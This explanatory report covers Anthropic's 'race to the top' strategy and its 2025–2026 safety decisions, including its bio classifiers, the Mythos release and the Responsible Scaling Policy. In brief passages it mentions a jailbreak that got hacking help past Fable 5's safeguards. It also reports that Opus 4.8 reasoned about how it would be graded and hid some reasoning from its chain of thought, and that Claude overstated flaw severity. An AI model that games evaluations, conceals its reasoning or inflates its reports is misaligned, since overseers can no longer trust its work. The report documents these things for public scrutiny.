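# Dario Amodei's October 2026 defense of Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy

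## Anthropic and the idea of a race to the top

On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, posted a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine recent actions by Anthropic that troubled him. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business and made AI safer (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He accepted blame for some of the items on Calvin's list but stood by the strategy behind Anthropic's conduct, which he calls the "race to the top".

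Anthropic works at the frontier, a term the industry uses for both the most capable current AI models and the few companies that build them. The strategy rests on Amodei's claim that if Anthropic builds such models responsibly and still prospers, its rivals will feel pressure to adopt the same practices. Critics have doubted since at least 2023 that this justifies building the models at all.

### Founding and legal form

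Amodei left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company raised $124 million in its first large funding round that May. Five years later, it raised $65 billion in a single round that put its expected value at $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

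Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Once the sale is complete, the seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the voting power on other matters put to stockholders, including the election of the remaining directors.

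Outside experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic's public benefit arrangements left it wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the legal form using Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run the site, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let a board turn down money for the sake of the company's mission, but the board still judges when to do so. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

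That permission matters because the race to the top requires a company willing to take on the burden of a practice before anyone else does.

### How the phrase changed its meaning

Anthropic used the phrase as early as September 2023, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Such a rule gives a company a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because each solution lets it build the next model. Anthropic hoped that if the other frontier companies adopted the same standard, competition would drive safety work directly, creating a "race to the top".

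In that version, the companies race because they have all accepted the same rule. The idea soon became looser. The introduction to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, a meeting of governments and companies in November 2023, expressed the hope that companies and countries would build on each other's frameworks. By the time of TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a profile based on three days at the company's headquarters, Amodei was arguing that the way Anthropic competed in the market could itself set off the race, through example and rivalry rather than a shared rule.

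He described this looser version in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called it Anthropic's "theory of change", a charity-sector term for an organisation's account of how its actions are supposed to produce the result it wants. His main example was interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, led the company's early work on it. Anthropic published the research even though it had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then set up interpretability teams, some because the work inspired them and some, Amodei thought, because they did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic.

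### The mechanism, step by step

Amodei gave his fullest account a few weeks after his reply to Calvin, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He begins by arguing that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and are not fixed like those of a dice roll.

Amodei is concerned about two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model as a tool, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Its likelihood depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop. Its likelihood depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something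 looks wrong.

A careful company can improve those odds only for its own models, and a careless competitor's model can still do the damage. Amodei's answer to this problem is the race to the top, which works in three ways.

In the simplest case, Anthropic develops a technique that makes models safer and publishes it so that other companies can use it. This hardly depends on competition, since a rival may adopt the technique because it is free and works. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei regards the company's published safety research as a public good.

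Recruitment can also spread responsible practices, since they attract talented people and companies that lose those people have a reason to match the practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a particular practice. Amodei says he asks these new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He compares the whole process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, describing it as decentralised, often unspoken and therefore easy to underestimate.

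The last channel is public oversight. Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of the risks its models pose, which helps society oversee the industry. A legislator who has read how a model behaved in testing is better able to write rules for all such models, including those of companies that publish nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the recruitment channel, because it is the only one of the three that could change a company's behavior against its wishes. The essay's evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, in which he names no company that changed course and calls the practice only "X". The 2024 interview gives a specific example, interpretability, but a rival might also have hired interpretability researchers because the field had begun to produce results. His story shows that the pressure is plausible but gives little indication of how strong it is.

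Amodei also writes that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. That race would have one winner, and the argument for it would depend on Anthropic winning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he had said that it does not matter who wins a race to the bottom, where companies cut corners to release products sooner, because everyone loses. If companies compete over good practices instead, he said, it again does not matter who wins, or even who started it. He described the aim as moving the whole industry into a "better equilibrium".

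In the same interview, Amodei accepted that each time the strategy succeeds, Anthropic loses a commercial advantage. Once other companies have interpretability teams, a job candidate who cares about interpretability has less reason to choose Anthropic, and Anthropic has to come up with something new. Anthropic also trains its models using a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. OpenAI later published a comparable document, its Model Spec. Amodei counted this as a second example of the race to the top, and added that the Model Spec had some features Anthropic could borrow for its own list.

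### When a rival copies and when it does not

Through the recruitment channel, a rival copies a practice when the hires and customers it would otherwise lose are worth more to it than the practice costs. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates the limits of this.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a detailed risk report with each new model and a rival does not. Every year, this leads ten researchers, each worth $2 million to the rival, to choose Anthropic instead, along with customers who would have brought the rival $10 million in profit. The rival therefore loses $30 million a year by not publishing reports. Writing them would cost it $5 million, so it decides to write them.

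Now suppose Anthropic decides that a whole line of products is too dangerous to sell, and the same line earns the rival $2 billion a year. The feeling is stronger this time, so fifty researchers leave the rival or stay away, as do customers worth $300 million in profit. The rival keeps the products because it loses $400 million by keeping them and would lose $2 billion by dropping them.

The table adds a practice with a moderate cost, which is an extra month of testing before each release. It also adds a column showing what happens if Anthropic falls behind the frontier and its ability to attract hires and customers halves.

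| Practice (invented figures, per year) | Cost of copying | Cost of not copying, Anthropic leading | Cost of not copying, Anthropic behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed risk reports | $5 million | $30 million: rival copies | $15 million: rival copies |
| Extra month of testing | $20 million | $30 million: rival copies | $15 million: rival does not copy |
| Ban on a large product line | $2 billion | $400 million: rival does not copy | $200 million: rival does not copy |

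How much a practice reduces the danger affects a rival's decision to adopt it only to the extent that recruits and customers know and care about that reduction. One would therefore expect cheap, visible practices to spread first, and expensive ones to spread slowly or not at all, even when they protect people more. This report later considers whether rivals have behaved this way.

If nobody copies an expensive practice, Anthropic keeps paying for it alone while its competitors spend the difference on better models. It can hold out for a while if its board is willing, which depends partly on the company's legal form. A law changes competitors' incentives more, because a large enough fine makes even the ban on the product line worth copying. Amodei has not claimed that example alone is enough. In the 2024 interview, he expected a combination of the race to the top, policies like the RSP and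 selective regulation to improve the industry's incentives.

### The objection that Anthropic speeds up the field

A company can only exert this pull if people want to work for it and buy from it, which in AI requires very good models. Each very good model gives competitors a reason to hurry. A reader made this point in 2023, commenting on *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of the company's outlook posted to a forum. The reader asked what purpose releasing Claude to the public served, since the only effect seemed to be to increase "arms race dynamics", and added that if Anthropic was doing it to pay for safety research, it should say so.

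Anthropic had seen the problem, and in the same statement it described a trade-off: some safety research needs large models, but the research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei made a similar argument to TIME, saying that what dangers AI systems will pose is "an empirical question" and that answering it requires building and studying powerful ones. This is a separate defence of working at the frontier, and it would hold even if rivals copied nothing. It supports building powerful models for research much better than it supports selling them.

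By 2025 critics within the AI safety community had extended the objection to Anthropic's founding. They argued that by starting another well-funded competitor, the founders had reduced the time available for solving safety problems, and that Anthropic's own safety work could not make up for the loss. Others in the community replied that investors would have funded a similar company anyway, and that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, frontier AI would be built by the people least worried about it.

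Much of this disagreement depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast, little time has been lost and any practice Anthropic spreads is a gain. If Anthropic's models led them to move faster, the benefit of those practices has to outweigh the lost time. Amodei makes the same comparison when he writes that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. His claim is hard to confirm or refute because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

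Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, makes a different version of the objection. To raise its rivals' standards, Anthropic has to stay competitive at making the very thing it calls dangerous, and Dubach thinks the rivals' incentive to copy it weakens as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. This argument is only half convincing. A stronger Anthropic also takes more hires and customers from companies that refuse to copy it, which should strengthen the incentive. But hard competition also makes restraint harder, because a month of extra testing hurts a company more when a rival's better model is about to come out. Anthropic's lead therefore increases both the benefits and the drawbacks of copying it, and which increases faster probably differs from one practice to the next.

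In the November essay, Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in Anthropic's position. A leading company can pull others upward with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy as a whole. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this could be done safely. He now also wants the industry to slow down, a change from only steering development well at full speed.

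Amodei writes in a footnote that, contrary to what he calls a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. This is consistent with his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei wrote in that reply that the forces behind the race were "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier, though Constantin took him to mean that the strategy works only for such a company.

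The concession weakens Amodei's case for staying in front. If the strategy also works from second or third place, someone can accept it without accepting that Anthropic should lead. Amodei then has to show separately that the extra influence on rivals outweighs the extra speed. He estimates neither, and points instead to Anthropic's record and to the many occasions on which, he says, it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

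## Safety choices that cost Anthropic business, 2025 to June 2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic made most of the decisions that Amodei later listed for Calvin. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much money some of them cost the company. For others, the main evidence of a sacrifice is Amodei's word, and one or two may have helped Anthropic commercially.

### Biological safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against people who want help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main one was a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and cut off any exchange that looks like weapons work.

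Later models have broader classifiers. Those on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also flag requests about cybersecurity and about building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the release. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most blocked requests instead.

Much of the biology that could help an attacker also helps people who make vaccines. Either might ask how a virus escapes the immune system, and the classifier often has little besides the question to distinguish them. Its designers therefore have to decide how strict to make it. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a reason to err on the strict side: in biology, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, and a catastrophe could be much worse than one caused by hacking.

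A strict classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, even with a small error rate, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude receives a million biology requests a month, and 100 of them come from people trying to make a weapon. A strict classifier catches 99 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 20,000. That is about 200 harmless requests blocked for every dangerous one. A looser setting might wrongly flag only 1,000 requests but let 20 dangerous ones through. The strict classifier will look absurd to nearly every scientist who runs into it, but it may still be the better choice if one successful attack could kill thousands of people.

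Vetting users makes the trade-off less severe. If half of the harmless requests in the example came from laboratories that Anthropic had checked, it could turn the classifier off for them and avoid about 10,000 wrongful blocks a month. This would not let more attackers through, as long as none passed the checks or stole an approved account. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026, when it gave a small number of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the strict biology and cyber safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

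Constantin reported that, according to Amodei, biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. The benefit is harder to judge than the cost, because a blocked request does not show whether the person could have carried out the plan or got the same help elsewhere.

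Critics saw a commercial motive mainly in a different restriction, which limited the models' help with building advanced AI. Anthropic said it was worried about AI development speeding up, but the Center for AI Safety reported that critics suggested it might simply want to stop its models from helping competitors. Anthropic had at first planned to pass requests for this help to a weaker model without telling the user, but it dropped the secrecy after an outcry.

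### Chinese-owned companies and chip exports

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not sell Claude. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models or serve the Chinese military.

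In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion when it made the decision, so the sacrifice was substantial. It soon mattered less financially, because annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* in Transformer, a weekly policy newsletter.

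Nobody has measured the safety benefit of restricting Chinese developers' access to Claude. Those developers kept advancing, and in October 2026 Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Unrestricted access might have got them there sooner, or it might have made little difference.

Anthropic has also campaigned for stricter US controls on exporting advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Amodei credits the existing controls with much of the US lead in AI. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step.

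This advocacy may have annoyed companies that sell chips, but it cost Anthropic no obvious revenue. Anthropic buys chips, and the controls hold back some of its competitors, so they serve its commercial interest as well as its stated principle. Critics have mostly attacked the reasoning. Transformer reported that the China scholar Jeffrey Ding said an Anthropic paper on US-China competition rested on unfounded assumptions about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how quickly its abilities will spread. The Decoder made a broader complaint in its headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that he treats AI as a weapon in a struggle between states.

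### SB 53 and the published record

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

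The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. An AI model would also have to contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly how, or which tests and precautions would work. A detailed law written then might have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where most of the compliance effort could go to a fixed list of requirements that omitted a serious risk. The company therefore asked lawmakers to start by requiring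 developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents, so that later laws could draw on the evidence. It also supported New York's RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits.

Complying costs a company like Anthropic little. OpenAI endorsed the stricter Illinois law too, which Transformer took as a sign that frontier companies did not expect it to be onerous. The political damage was greater. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. That accusation doesn't fit SB 53 well, because the law's main duties apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not to the start-ups that an established company would most want to burden.

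Anthropic had already been publishing more than the law would require. With each major model it issues a system card, also called a model card, a long document describing the model's abilities, behaviour in tests and risks. It also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models taken together. These documents can embarrass the company, and competitors could quote them to customers. Transformer noted, for example, that Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model tended to reason about how it would be graded, and that researchers had found some evidence of reasoning that did not appear in its written chain of thought. Publishing also lets outsiders check Anthropic's claims against its own data, as the research group Epoch AI did when it assessed how good the Mythos models were at hacking.

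### The February 2026 dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department since July 2025. Early in 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed it to accept a clause allowing "all lawful" uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement.

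The word "lawful" mattered because Amodei thinks current law permits too much. Government agencies can buy the personal data Americans give to private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI would make such analysis far more revealing, and he wants Congress to close the loophole. He is less absolute about fully autonomous weapons. He accepts a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries if they answer to courts and senior officers, but wants to ban their use inside the United States.

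The department held that the government, not the supplier, decides how to use what it buys, within the law. At the end of February it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also endangered the company's business with other defence contractors. The legal battle was still going on in the summer, according to *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

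Anthropic risked more than the value of one contract, because it had made an enemy of the government that regulates it. Its revenue still grew quickly that spring. The refusal may also have won concessions. Transformer reported that by late May the government was negotiating a new contract for classified work that left out the "all lawful use" clause and barred use of the model on Americans' data.

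The refusal covered only those two uses. In June the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, as the Center for AI Safety noted.

### Mythos, from February to June 2026

Amodei says Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models in February 2026. On 7 April the company announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not sell the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was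 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In early June it added about 150 more organisations to the project (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

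Specialists disagreed about Project Glasswing. Independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare. Security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release the details.

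On 22 May Anthropic wrote in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that it was still holding the model back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Within about a week it told customers to expect Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The safeguards may have been nearly ready in May, but changing position in eighteen days was still quick for a company that says it waits for evidence.

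Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no narrower way to comply, so it shut off both models for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get hacking help that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those on any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. If users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose much the same danger.

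Constantin reported that Amodei wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He is probably right that the delay hurt Anthropic, since a company that sells its best model four months early can win customers who then stay. But Anthropic would have spent some weeks testing any new model before selling it, so part of the time from February to June was not a sacrifice. The $100 million was in usage credits, which may have cost Anthropic less than that to provide. Anthropic also received a great deal of publicity for having a model too dangerous to sell.

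### Epoch AI's review of the hacking claims

The delay only made sense if Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, and by May many security specialists doubted that it was. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after the announcement, the early alarm looked exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence.

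Its researchers separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, both of which an attacker needs. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in a program, and exploiting it means working out how to use that weakness to make the program do something it should not, such as run the attacker's code.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute had also found a clear advance in its own simulated attacks (*Our evaluation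 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious published flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

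This supports holding back the model more than it supports Anthropic's publicity. If older models could already find many flaws, attackers could too, but they lacked an easy way to turn those flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview had its largest lead in that skill. It was seven months ahead of trend in April, so a typical leading model could be expected to catch up in roughly November. Anthropic's remark in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos suggests this estimate was about right. By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already believed that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

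### How many of the flaws anyone fixed

A head start protects people only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers find them. The companies that used Mythos Preview on their own products seem to have done this quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6's help two versions earlier. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

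The situation is different for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The counts below come from Anthropic's own scans of this software. The May figures for reports and patches come from the company's public dashboard as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

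| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Less than three weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic knew of 97 patches in all the open-source projects it had scanned. It said in May that the number was low because maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the details become public, it probably didn't know about some patches, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. Several had asked it to send reports more slowly. Five months later the share patched had doubled but was still small. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four more years to get through the reports they already had.

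The true backlog is smaller, because many of the reports are wrong. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% serious or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

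Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixed flaws in November, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck published his count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The German writer Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the two numbers measure different things. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repaired in their own products.

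Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger did not match Anthropic's account. His figure is weak evidence either way, because attackers would have used few of them if the flaws were never very useful or if defenders had repaired the important ones in time.

The delay gave defenders time, and large companies with paid security staff made good use of it. Volunteers got a long list of problems and little extra help with them. A longer delay would have helped them only if Anthropic or somebody else had also paid people to check the reports and write the patches. Anthropic itself identified this human work as the bottleneck in May, yet it released Fable 5 while most of the flaws it had reported were still open. After that, the public's safety depended on the classifiers and on how soon a rival model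 could do the same things without them.

### A request for power to block models

The Mythos episode changed what Anthropic asked of governments. In his June essay, Amodei argues that transparency laws were right when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that Mythos Preview had made this clear for hacking, and biological risks might soon follow. He proposes regulating frontier models like aircraft. An outside body would test them, and the government could block or withdraw any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

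The Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay, proposed rules covering biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of AI research where it could make the other three worse (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

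Each company would have to publish a system card with every significantly more capable model and a risk report at least every six months. The public report should let readers reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's best models would then publish its own assessment, including any disagreement. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards. The regular risk reports and independent evaluators would be new.

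A government agency could act if a company skipped these steps, chose an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go through a court, and might have to rely on those grounds rather than its own opinion of the risk.

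The proposal is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Anthropic asked for the government to have power to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but let lawmakers choose the methods. A government that only fined companies after a release would arguably satisfy the proposal. Still, it went well beyond any law Anthropic had backed before, and the penalties for each company, including Anthropic, would grow with its worldwide revenue.

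A law requiring long reports would cost Anthropic less than a competitor that publishes little, because Anthropic already writes them. Someone who suspects the company of using regulation against rivals can cite this. But a race to the top is supposed to end with every company bound by the most careful company's practices, so someone who sincerely believes in the strategy would ask for the same law.

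The June order blocked Fable 5 without such rules in place. The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities" as its basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The framework's suggested limits would have required an agency to identify a specific violation and to treat equally capable models from other companies the same way. They would also have let Anthropic ask a court for a quick review.

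Anthropic also said in the framework that Congress should not preempt, or override, state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures proposed in the framework. Even then, Anthropic said, the federal law should replace only state rules on the same narrow functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and obeying it should not protect a company from being sued under state law.

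## How Anthropic's safety commitments changed, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its firm rule for keeping dangerous models off the market, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In June it asked for a law that could do the same thing, and by October Amodei was having to defend the company's decision to drop its own rule.

### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic wrote the first version when language models were essentially chat programs. It wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly, so it made conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards.

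Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 covered models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The ASL-3 safeguards included the biological classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it better understood models that capable.

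The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Suppose a model in training could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Anthropic's classifiers missed many of the dangerous requests. Anthropic would have had to stop until the classifiers improved, even if a competitor was about to release an equally capable model with no classifiers.

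Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Even so, people could easily think that Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

### Smaller revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the main promise but loosened some of the rules around it. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that its original threshold for this ability did not call for them, so a model that reached it would now only undergo more tests while the company hurried to prepare stronger safeguards. Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams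 to put frequency ahead of quality.

Other parts of the new version were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. It also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and could no longer rely on a fixed list of tests that might miss something.

At the same time, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the 2023 rules and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try a task several times and counting the best result. Leaving these out makes a model look safer than it is, but Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

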